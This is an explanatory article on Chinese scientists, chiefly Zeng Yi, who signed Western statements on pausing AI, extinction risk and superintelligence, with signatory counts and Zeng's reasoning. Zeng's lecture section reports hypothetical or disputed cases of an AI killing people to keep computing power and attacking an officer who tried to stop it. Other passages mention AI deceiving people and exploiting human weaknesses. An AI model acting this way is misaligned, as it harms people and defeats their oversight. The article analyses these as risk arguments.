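# Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers and the Western statements on pausing AI and on extinction risk

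## The three statements and the institute behind the Chinese signatures

Between March 2023 and October 2025, two American nonprofit organisations published three short statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and invited scientists to sign them. The pause letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The extinction statement, a single sentence, urged the world to treat the risk that AI might wipe out humanity as a priority. The superintelligence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Few people in China signed. The best known who did is Zeng Yi, for years a professor at the Institute of Automation, an AI research institute in Beijing that is part of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences.

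### What each statement asks

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on the risks of AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It is dated 22 March 2023 but became widely known about a week later. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asks all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange a pause quickly.

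The labs were to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The list of requests to policymakers was longer and had no six-month deadline. It covered new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

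In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and that other AI research, and products already on the market, could carry on. It answered the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. One commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *FLI open letter* knew of no one except OpenAI who was training anything that large. If that was right, a scientist in Beijing who signed was in practice asking an American company to pause, and no lab in China. The institute also addressed the worry that other countries would use the pause to catch up, saying that six months is too short for that.

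When the six months ran out in September 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained in it that AI companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur".

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the much shorter extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. It sets no deadline, proposes no measures and doesn't specify whose priority this should be. A short preamble explains that experts who worried about the most severe risks found it hard to say so, and that a public list of signatories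 would let them see how many others shared their concern.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim than the one-sentence statement people signed. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the statement compares priorities and does not specify the size of the risk.

The Future of Life Institute also sponsored the superintelligence statement. The institute's web page dates the text to 22 September 2025, but *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, its newsletter from that autumn, gives the release date as 22 October, and its social media posts fit the later date. *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports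 developing it. It sets no deadline for meeting these conditions, so the prohibition could be short or permanent.

The statement doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, who would judge that scientists had reached a consensus, or which country's public would have to agree. Its preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, the date now shown on the institute's site), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". In the same release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent signatories, says that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading of a text that calls for a "prohibition", but it shows how he understood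 what he was signing.

### Signing one and refusing another

A temporary halt, a ranking of priorities and a conditional prohibition are different kinds of request, and many people have supported one but rejected another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and two months later signed the extinction statement. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance. But the statement needs less nuance than the letter, because it doesn't ask anyone to stop anything.

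Fortune (2023) reported that in early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that China wouldn't stop if the United States did. In the same days, he also said he thought the risk was existential and close enough that people needed to work hard on it right away. He then signed the extinction statement and, in 2025, the superintelligence statement. These positions are consistent, because someone can believe that a danger is comparable to nuclear war and also that a six-month halt by a few companies would do nothing to reduce it.

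The opposite combination also makes sense, although people discuss it less. The pause letter gives several reasons for stopping, including machine-made propaganda and job losses, and a person who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could sign it for those reasons alone. The same person could sign the superintelligence statement for similar reasons, since its preamble lists economic displacement, lost freedoms and threats to national security before "potential human extinction".

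What about signing the superintelligence statement after refusing the pause letter? One blogger who had declined the pause letter as "deeply flawed", and had gladly signed the extinction statement, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that the newest text sits between the other two. It prescribes more than a ranking does, but it leaves ordinary AI alone. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years away can therefore support the prohibition and expect it to slow down nothing in the meantime. (The less time someone thinks is left, the more the same signature costs.)

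The same post recounts the main argument for refusing it, which came from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball thought that a prohibition would mean little without worldwide coordination, and that a world body strong enough to enforce it would itself be dangerous. The safety clause bothered him most, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue in practice if systems first had to be proven safe. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He has a point, but a reader who agrees with him could still have accepted the pause letter, which at least specified a length of time and a class of training runs.

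It is hard to see how anyone could sign the superintelligence statement and go on trying to build superintelligence now, or sign any of the three while believing that advanced AI carries no serious risk. Otherwise, we can infer very little about a person's view of one statement from their signature on another. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* draws similar distinctions: the Center's own extinction statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, the pause letter demanded a specific policy on a clear timetable, and the superintelligence statement tries both to show agreement and to call for action. Russell and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio signed all three. For anyone else, including anyone in China, signing the extinction statement is no evidence of support for a pause. The superintelligence statement also came more than two years after the other two,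 so someone who refused to sign in 2023 but signed in 2025 may simply have changed their mind.

### How a name gets onto a list

Signing the pause letter takes a minute, using an online form on its page. The Future of Life Institute offers the text in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories saw it only when someone asked them to sign, so they were agreeing to a finished text, and the institute conceded in its FAQs that not every signatory agreed with all of it.

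The Future of Life Institute says that every name it publishes goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a staff member. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared the signature online. The Center for AI Safety said at the launch of the extinction statement that it had confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact.

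The featured names and the total count are therefore different kinds of evidence. The pause letter now shows 31,810 signatures. The superintelligence statement had almost 65,000 within weeks of its release, and the institute's page has since shown 134,015. An earlier total of 71,390 on the statement's own site included 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through another group, Ekō. These totals count people who filled in a form and passed a fairly light check. The short list at the top names people the organisers wanted to display and had checked more carefully. The extinction statement began with a selected list, on which Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. None of the lists is a sample of scientific opinion, in China or anywhere else, because signatories volunteered or were invited.

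In the pause letter's first days, signatures didn't get even the light check, and the list filled with prank entries. One was for Xi Jinping. A LessWrong reader copied it out at the time, and it gave his country as the "Poeple's Republic of China" and listed a string of foreign decorations. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, the Guardian also reported the Xi entry, along with a false one for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he didn't support the letter. The copied entry and the press report leave little doubt that Xi's name was on the list, and the entry was certainly a hoax.

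The Future of Life Institute has admitted, without naming Xi, that false signatures were added to the letter. It said in its FAQs that someone had shared the letter on social media before it was ready to publish, and that people had then "incorrectly and maliciously" added names. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell quotes Aguirre confirming that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top of the list. After that, the institute stopped displaying new names until its checks could catch up.

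Screenshots and copies of the list from late March 2023 are unreliable for counting Chinese signatories, because anyone could type a Chinese name and university into the form that week.

### The Academy, the Institute and Zeng Yi

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the Chinese state's leading research organisation. Founded in 1949, it reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, and runs more than a hundred research institutes and its own university. It elects distinguished scientists as members, as an honorary society does, but it is also a very large employer, and most of its researchers are not members. The Institute of Automation, founded in 1956, is its centre for AI and works on pattern recognition, robotics and computing modelled on the brain.

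A professor there is therefore paid by the state, which is partly why the affiliation beside a signature is of interest. It should not be given too much weight, because the lists give affiliations to identify signatories, and a professor's signature does not make the Academy or the Institute a party to the statement.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety listed Zeng as professor and director of the Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab at the Institute of Automation. He almost certainly worked at the institute when the pause letter came out two months earlier, because GESDA's *Yi Zeng*, an undated and apparently older profile from a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, already lists him as a professor there and deputy director of its centre for brain-inspired AI. The profile also lists him as a member of a national AI governance committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, which made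 him a government adviser as well as a government employee.

Zeng also founded the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research group that studies the long-term effects and risks of AI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists it among his posts, along with a seat on the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI.

By the time of the superintelligence statement he held more titles, several of them in AI safety. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), from April of that year, still lists his professorship at the Institute of Automation first, followed by his posts as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and founding director of a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". Superalignment is the effort to keep AI that is smarter than people in line with human interests. On 5 November 2025, two weeks after the statement's release, he lectured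 at Peking University, and his hosts introduced him in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* by his posts at the Institute of Automation and the safety institute. In February 2026 the state newspaper still called him a researcher at the Institute of Automation, in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He was thus on the Academy's staff at the date of all three statements. By July 2026 Chinese media were introducing him as a chair professor at Renmin University in Beijing, as in 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report by the news site Guancha.

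## How many people from China signed

About eighteen people who worked in mainland China or Hong Kong are named as signatories of at least one of the three statements. Twelve of them signed the extinction statement, the only one whose list is short enough to count in full. The other two have far more signatures, and the count for them includes only people whom reporters or the organisers singled out, so the real numbers are almost certainly higher.

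These counts go by where people worked when they signed, not by nationality. They exclude Taiwan, whose digital minister, Audrey Tang, signed the extinction statement, and they list Hong Kong separately from the mainland.

### The extinction statement

When the extinction statement came out, TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories. They were Zeng Yi and two people from Tsinghua University in Beijing: Ya-Qin Zhang, the dean of its institute for AI industry research, and Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor.

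The list on the Center for AI Safety's site on 31 May 2023, a day after the launch, had 376 names, including those three. It also had a fourth person from the mainland, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. TechNode may have left Tse out because he is not a scientist. Two philosophers in Hong Kong were also on the list, Nathaniel Sharadin of the University of Hong Kong and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen of Hong Kong Baptist University. The number at launch was three, four or six, depending on whether one counts Chinese AI experts, everyone on the mainland, or everyone on the mainland and in Hong Kong.

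No one from a Chinese AI company was on the list that day. More than thirty people from Google DeepMind were.

By October 2024 the Center for AI Safety had about 690 names on the list, and six of the new ones belong in this count:

- Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute
- Hengjin Cai, a professor of computer science at Wuhan University, who also helps to run a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence
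- Hongwei Qin, a research director at SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for image recognition
- Hongyi Zhang, a research scientist at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok
- Alvin Wang Graylin, the China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC
- Bryan Druzin, who teaches law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong

That makes nine on the mainland and three in Hong Kong. Hongyi Zhang is the least certain of the twelve, because his entry doesn't give a location and ByteDance employs researchers in several countries. Zeng is the only person on either version of the list from the Institute of Automation or any other part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

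The list is not alphabetical, and names from the mainland group are concentrated near the top. At launch, all three of TechNode's experts were among the first thirteen of 376 names. Zhan, an assistant professor, was several places above Stuart Russell, who is far better known. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety displayed fifty leading names, including five from the mainland group: Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhan, Jianyi Zhang and Graylin. The group therefore made up one in ten of the leading names, but fewer than one in fifty of the whole list. The organisers presumably wanted to show that concern about extinction wasn't confined to the West, which is a reasonable aim, but anyone who reads only the top of the page will overestimate how many people in China signed.

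The January 2026 display also shows that none of those five had taken their name off in the years since signing.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute gives no breakdown by country for the pause letter's 31,810 signatures. Zeng's own signature is well documented. 沈 (2023), who interviewed him for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao in May 2023, named him as a signatory and asked why he thought a six-month pause was necessary. Zeng answered the question and did not dispute that he had signed. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also credits him with signing both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

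No colleague of Zeng's at the Institute of Automation is known to have signed the pause letter. This is weak evidence that none did, because the list has almost 32,000 names and a junior researcher there could have signed without any journalist noticing.

Most of the other known names come from the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, for which the Hong Kong newspaper interviewed signatories there and on the mainland. Their reasons for signing varied widely. A signatory named Cai, very probably the Hengjin Cai who later joined the extinction statement, was the most worried about machines outgrowing people. He told the paper that some had thought AI would take decades or even centuries to surpass people, but "we only have a couple of years". Because ChatGPT had learned from human writing, he saw no reason to trust that a smarter system would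 inherit only the good side of humans or keep any compassion for them. Although he had signed a letter calling for a pause, he proposed that people use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI in the metaverse and coach it to be good.

Another signatory, surnamed Zhang, expected GPT-4 and larger models to raise productivity and put many people out of work. He hoped for a better system to coordinate what the big companies were doing, though he didn't agree with everything in the letter. A third, Zhao, of the company Tricorder, objected to the new practice of using ChatGPT to grade research papers, which he saw as the start of letting AI judge human work. Chen Yongli, the founder of Edgenesis, a start-up that works on connecting everyday devices to the internet, was among those who warned against taking ChatGPT's power lightly.

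The only Hong Kong signatory in the article is Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong. He explained his signature by saying that the university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a position on homework and assessment. "We're not banning this forever," he said. The university's pause was about as long as the one the letter asked for, but the letter did not ask people to stop using existing products.

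Of these five people, only Cai gave the South China Morning Post a reason that had much to do with losing control of AI. The others were mostly concerned about jobs, exams and the conduct of large companies, which a person can worry about without believing that AI might kill everyone. Adding the Chinese signatories of the pause letter to those of the extinction statement would therefore not give a count of Chinese scientists who fear extinction.

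The newspaper also wrote that many other Chinese signatories shared Cai's concerns. It gave no figure, but "many" implies more than the handful it interviewed. Zeng brings the number of named signatories to six. These six can't be used to estimate the Chinese share of the 31,810 signatures, because they are only the people a reporter happened to reach.

### The superintelligence statement

Three people in China are on record as signing the superintelligence statement, and all three are more prominent than most of those who signed in 2023.

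Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Future of Life Institute named him in its newsletter beside Bengio, Russell and Hinton. Yao is also an elected member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though he doesn't work at one of its institutes, so the signatories include at least one Academy member, whatever the answer about Zeng. He was not on the extinction statement's list in October 2024. His general view is better documented than any reasons he gave for signing. According to MIRI, he had warned in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and had called for attention to existential risks.

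The second is Ya-Qin Zhang. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a report on the launch, named him along with Yao and described him as a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. If the report is right, he is the only person in China with a documented signature on both the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. The evidence for his signature comes from press reports, whereas the organiser has named the other two.

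Peng Zhang, the third, is the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models also known as Zhipu AI. His is the most surprising name, because his company trains the kind of system that might lead to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight AI companies by whether their people signed. Six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed, but none was in company leadership. Zhang was the only one of the eight companies' chief executives to sign. The institute found no signatories at the other two Chinese companies in the comparison, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

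Of the three Chinese companies, one had its chief executive on the list and two had nobody. One man's signature can't show that Chinese AI companies are more willing than American ones to accept a prohibition. The institute's summaries also aren't entirely consistent, since its newsletter mentioned researchers from Meta among the signatories, while the company comparison gives "None" for Meta.

As with the pause letter, nobody has published the share of signatories who are from China, and any estimate would depend on which total is used. Asia Business Daily reported more than 800 signatories at launch. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 in a social media post the same day, and later a total of 134,015. The Chinese names come from among the prominent signatories, and nobody has sorted the rest by country.

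### Did Zeng sign in 2025?

It is unclear from the public record whether Zeng signed the superintelligence statement. Neither Asia Business Daily nor the Future of Life Institute's newsletter mentions him as a signatory, but each gives only a few Chinese names as examples. Hardin's launch release names no signatories from China, not even Yao.

The absence of a third Zeng signature from MIRI's memo is weak evidence that he did not sign the 2025 statement. The memo collects signs of Chinese concern about AI, came out nine months after the statement, and lists Zeng's two earlier signatures with a footnote for each, so a third would have helped its case. However, it also omits Yao's signature, which the organiser has confirmed, even though it quotes Yao on another matter. MIRI seems to have overlooked the 2025 statement altogether.

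The evidence on the other side is that Zeng agrees with much of the statement. In February 2026 China Daily published an interview with him, with an introduction that described the open letter and the scientists who supported it. He said it is better to slow down a little than to rush into something irreversible. The introduction doesn't call him a signatory, and he doesn't ask for a prohibition in the published excerpts. He went further two months later, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. According to MIRI, he said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe, which is very close to saying that the statement's first condition has not been met.

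It would therefore not be surprising if Zeng had signed, but a state-employed scientist could have reasons to agree with a statement without signing it. Hardin refers readers to the statement's website for the full list of signatories. An entry there that the organisers had verified, or a public declaration by Zeng, would show that he signed. Without either, it is safe to count him as a signatory of only two of the three statements.

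### The names together

The table gives each person's institution at the time of signing, so Zeng appears under the Institute of Automation and not under Renmin University.

| Name | Institution | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Pause letter; extinction statement (at launch); superintelligence statement unconfirmed |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Extinction statement (at launch); superintelligence statement (press reports) |
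| Xianyuan Zhan | Tsinghua University | Extinction statement (at launch) |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Extinction statement (at launch) |
| Hengjin Cai | Wuhan University | Pause letter (very probably); extinction statement (added later) |
| Jianyi Zhang | Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Extinction statement (added later) |
| Hongwei Qin | SenseTime | Extinction statement (added later) |
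| Hongyi Zhang | ByteDance, country not given | Extinction statement (added later) |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | HTC, China president | Extinction statement (added later) |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Superintelligence statement |
| Peng Zhang | Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Superintelligence statement |
| Chen Yongli | Edgenesis | Pause letter |
| Zhao (surname only) | Tricorder | Pause letter |
| Zhang (surname only) | Not established | Pause letter |
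| Alfonso Ngan | University of Hong Kong | Pause letter |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | University of Hong Kong | Extinction statement (at launch) |
| Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen | Hong Kong Baptist University | Extinction statement (at launch) |
| Bryan Druzin | Chinese University of Hong Kong | Extinction statement (added later) |

Five of the eighteen have the surname Zhang. One of them is known only by that surname and could be the same person as one of the other four, which would make the total seventeen.

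Nobody in the table has a confirmed signature on all three statements. Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang each have two, and Cai very probably does too. Everyone else appears once, so the statements did not share a fixed group of Chinese signatories.

### China's share

The share of signatories working in China can be calculated only for the extinction statement. At launch, four of its 376 signatories (1.1 per cent) worked on the mainland, or six (1.6 per cent) including Hong Kong. By October 2024, nine of about 690 signatories (1.3 per cent) worked on the mainland, or twelve (1.7 per cent) including Hong Kong.

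These percentages are slightly unfair to China as a measure of scientific opinion, because the list includes many people who have nothing to do with AI research, such as the musician Grimes and a former president of Estonia. The Center for AI Safety labels some signatories "AI Scientists" and most of the others "Other Notable Figures". At launch, roughly 160 people were labelled "AI Scientists", and three of them, just under 2 per cent, worked in mainland China. That percentage is the better one to compare with China's share of the world's AI researchers.

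There is no agreed figure for the share of AI researchers who work in mainland China. It depends on whether one counts people who publish papers, people with relevant degrees or people in AI jobs, and on how senior they have to be. The exact figure hardly matters for this comparison. If the share were one in ten, which is almost certainly too low, a list that mirrored the profession would have had about sixteen mainland scientists among its 160. If it were one in five, the list would have had thirty-two. The actual list had three, and chance alone doesn't explain a gap that large.

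The way the organisers built the list might explain why so few people from China signed. They began with people they could reach and persuade before the launch, and the names reflect this. The University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor, had eleven people on the launch list, nearly three times as many as all of mainland China. Word presumably spread among colleagues in Toronto in a way that it did not in Beijing or Shanghai. The difference doesn't show that Toronto has more AI scientists than China, or that they are more worried.

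The signatures added later are a partial test of this explanation. Once the list was public, anyone could apply to join it, subject to the organisers' checks. About 310 more names had appeared by October 2024, and six of those people (1.9 per cent) worked in mainland China or Hong Kong, barely above the 1.6 per cent at launch. So the initial invitations can't be the full explanation, although the test is rough because the form was in English, on an American website, and someone in China had to hear about it first.

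Five professors at Japanese universities were on the launch list, compared with three from mainland Chinese institutions, even though Japan has a much smaller research system. Distance from California and a different working language are obstacles in Japan too. But the numbers are so small that one professor emailing a few friends could account for the difference.

By 2025 the organisers had closer ties to some leading Chinese scientists. Yao, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang had all signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint texts on severe AI risks. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had signed one too, according to the participants' profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The organisers could easily have asked Yao, Zeng or Zhang personally, but probably not a typical professor in Wuhan or Chengdu,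 so a list with a few eminent Chinese names and hardly any others may partly reflect whom Tegmark and his colleagues knew.

Place of work is also a poor stand-in for nationality. The launch list of the extinction statement has at least seven people with Chinese names at American universities, including Dawn Song of Berkeley, who is sixth on the list. Their names don't show where they grew up or which passports they hold, but some may well be Chinese scientists working abroad, and a count by employer assigns them all to the United States. It also adds Pietarinen, a foreign philosopher at a Hong Kong university, to the Chinese total. The percentages above are probably too low as a measure of what scientists from China believe. A count of people willing to sign while working for a Chinese institution should exclude Song and the others in America but include Pietarinen.

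Finally, signatories supplied their own affiliations, and the organisers don't keep them up to date. The January 2026 display still listed Mustafa Suleyman as head of Inflection AI and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, though both left those jobs in 2024. An email check can confirm that a person signed, but it won't catch a later move into or out of China. With only nine people on the mainland side, two such moves would change China's share by more than a fifth.

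## Zeng Yi's reasons for signing

Zeng explained his signature on the pause letter in a newspaper interview, where he expressed worry about companies that were moving too fast. He isn't known to have explained his signature on the extinction statement. The closest substitute is a briefing he gave to the United Nations Security Council seven weeks after the statement came out, in which he raised a different concern, the end of humanity.

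### Why six months

沈's interview with Zeng appeared in Wenhui Bao on 12 May 2023. Zeng said that large generative models develop so quickly that a potential risk can become a real one within weeks. AI companies were all building such models, he said, but few said how they would prevent harm. He argued that people were therefore experimenting too early and too aggressively with something they weren't ready for, and that they should stop, think and deal with some of the risks first.

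Zeng called the six months "only a proposal" and doubted that they would be long enough to think the risks through and guard against them. He still thought the period was worth trying and that any result would be much better than no preparation.

Zeng weakened his argument by giving no example of a risk that had become real within weeks. The harms he described were fake content that destroys trust and AI tools that take over roles in which somebody has to be accountable. Both can spread fast, but they came from products already on the market, which the pause letter did not cover. Zeng objected mostly to careless release and use, so a halt to training would have eased his worries only if the labs had worked on safety protocols during the pause.

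Zeng said that the threats from AI matter as much as climate change and may be more urgent. He didn't mention extinction in the interview.

He also seems comfortable signing texts he finds inadequate. He has signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, which he wrote with Guan and colleagues, criticises the red lines that the dialogues issued in Beijing in 2024. These would forbid AI systems, for example, to copy themselves without human approval or to seek power. The paper calls the list a first step, developed "in a somewhat ad hoc manner" and without a theory to justify it. He probably signed the pause letter for a similar reason, because he thought it was better than nothing.

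Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the letter, according to Logogram's blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* His name brings the number of known signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong to about nineteen. In mid-2025 Huang said that nobody should dull a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields. Zeng has never separated capability from safety so clearly. In 2023 he wanted each step in the technology to come with a step in ethics and safety, and in 2026 he said that developers should not weaken a safeguard because it might make a model less capable.

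### Dangerous without understanding

In the Wenhui Bao interview, Zeng also described current AI as information processing that only looks intelligent. He argued that a large model has no concept of "I" and so can't tell itself from others, which means it can't put itself in another's place, feel empathy or really understand an emotion. If a user types that they are unhappy and the model asks how it could cheer them up, it has only connected one piece of text with another.

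Eighteen days later, the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement with Zeng's name on it. A person can consistently believe that AI understands nothing and that it might kill everyone. The statement compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and viruses and warheads can kill people without understanding anything.

Zeng goes further and treats the lack of understanding as part of the danger, because people mistake a system that seems intelligent for one that can bear responsibility and hand decisions over to it. In his Security Council briefing, published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), he said that AI should not decide to take human life or conduct negotiations between countries, and that humans should always have the final say over nuclear weapons. He also complained about chatbots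 that write "I think" when there is no "I" in the model, because the phrase encourages people to believe the system can bear responsibility.

Zeng's undated slide deck *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) shows the reasoning behind the claim. On one slide, he asks what to do about machine intelligence that only seems intelligent "and may be Very Risky". Beside this he puts a view he credits to Alan Turing, that a machine which behaves as intelligently as a human is as intelligent as a human, and asks whether people should question it. If Zeng rejects that test, no performance by a machine can prove him wrong. That would explain why, after two and a half years of rapid progress, he told his hosts at Peking University in November 2025 that AI still lacked genuine understanding. Whether he is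 right hardly matters to the question of risk, since the harm a system can do depends on its abilities and on what people let it control.

Zeng gave two examples at Peking University, Yenching Academy reported. In the first, a hypothetical, people tell an AI to finish a complex calculation whatever the consequences, and it eliminates them to keep all the computing power for itself. He described the second as a true case, in which a military AI ordered to eliminate its targets whatever the consequences classified the officer who tried to stop it as an obstruction and tried to attack him.

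The first example illustrates his point well, because the machine needs no malice and no grasp of what a human life is. The second is doubtful because it closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told in 2023 and soon took back, explaining that it was a thought experiment and that no such test had happened. Yenching Academy's report gives no source for Zeng's version. If he meant Hamilton's story, he had only one hypothetical example.

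### Two routes to extinction

Zeng told the Security Council on 18 July 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short term and the long term. In the short term, he said, people have found no way to protect themselves from "AI's utilization on human weakness", and AI systems do not understand life or death. In the long term, he said, nobody has given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and finding such reasons may take decades.

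Most summaries of the speech keep only one of Zeng's two reasons. The United Nations' meeting summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes both the near-term and the long-term risk to human weakness and leaves out superintelligence. *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, explains the extinction risk only with the sentence about superintelligence. MIRI does the same, replacing the short-term reason with an ellipsis. Zeng fears both manipulation and a machine far cleverer than people, but the two arguments are not equally good.

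The short-term argument has a large gap. Zeng didn't specify which human weaknesses he meant or how exploiting them would kill everyone, rather than cause fraud, bad decisions or even a war. The rest of the briefing suggests that people could come to trust AI too much and let it into decisions about weapons, and that a mistake could then start a nuclear war. That is a serious possibility, but Zeng didn't connect the steps himself.

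His own research makes the connection harder to draw. The red-lines paper covers only existential risks that AI directly causes. It excludes the case of a man who asks an AI about his plan to destroy humanity, mistakes its analysis for approval and goes ahead, and that of a country that launches nuclear strikes because it fears its rivals' progress in AI. By this definition, a disaster that people cause by trusting AI too much would often not count as an AI-induced existential risk. One caused by an AI that actively manipulated people would, but Zeng's slides list AI that evolves "to use human limitations to achieve its goal" among the long-term risks, so the line between his two routes is less sharp than it was in New York.

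The long-term argument is stronger, and he usually explains it with ants. MIRI quotes an interview in which he says that a superintelligence, being so far above people, "will see humans as humans see ants". MIRI dates the interview to March 2024, but its footnote gives that date for the Concordia AI web page carrying the text, so Zeng may have said it earlier. In the interview's next sentence, he says that "many people believe" superintelligence will compete with humans for resources and even endanger their survival. He is reporting an opinion there, but he probably shares it, given the rest of his record.

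The comparison with ants doesn't by itself show that superintelligence would harm people. Having no reason to protect someone isn't the same as having a reason to hurt them. Most people who ignore ants never set out to kill any, but ants die when people want the ground for something else. The argument therefore also needs competition for resources as a premise, which Zeng supplied with his example of a machine that finishes a calculation whatever the consequences. With that premise, his argument is close to the one many Western researchers make, that a very capable system is dangerous if it is indifferent to people and seeks resources they also need.

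He told the Security Council that, according to his group's preliminary research, the remedy might require people to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. In the Peking University lecture, he asked whether anyone who worries about superintelligence has ever thought of protecting ants. He observed that chatbots asked about ants tend to list their uses in medicine, jam or animal feed.

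The argument that better treatment of ants would make people safer has two possible readings. The first is that AI learns from what people write and do, and will pick up their habit of valuing weaker creatures only for their usefulness. This is plausible, and Zeng has since made a version of the point explicitly. The second is that a superintelligence would look at how people behave and treat them as they deserve, which is speculation about the character of something that doesn't exist yet. Even the first has a practical problem, because it would require eight billion people to change their behavior by an unknown deadline.

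Zeng's long-term argument is a good reason to sign the extinction statement, which has no timetable. But if it takes decades to find a reason for superintelligence to protect people, a six-month pause is of almost no use, so the argument can't have been a good reason to sign the pause letter.

### From the Security Council to the People's Daily

In January 2026 Zeng explained his views on superintelligence to a much larger audience, in an interview with the party newspaper People's Daily. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), the Chinese text, is fuller than the English excerpts that China Daily ran a month later. The interviewer asked why so many scientists and public figures had signed the superintelligence statement. Zeng answered for the signatories in general, saying that the unknown worries everyone, because people hope superintelligence will be "super-altruistic" but it might be "super-malevolent".

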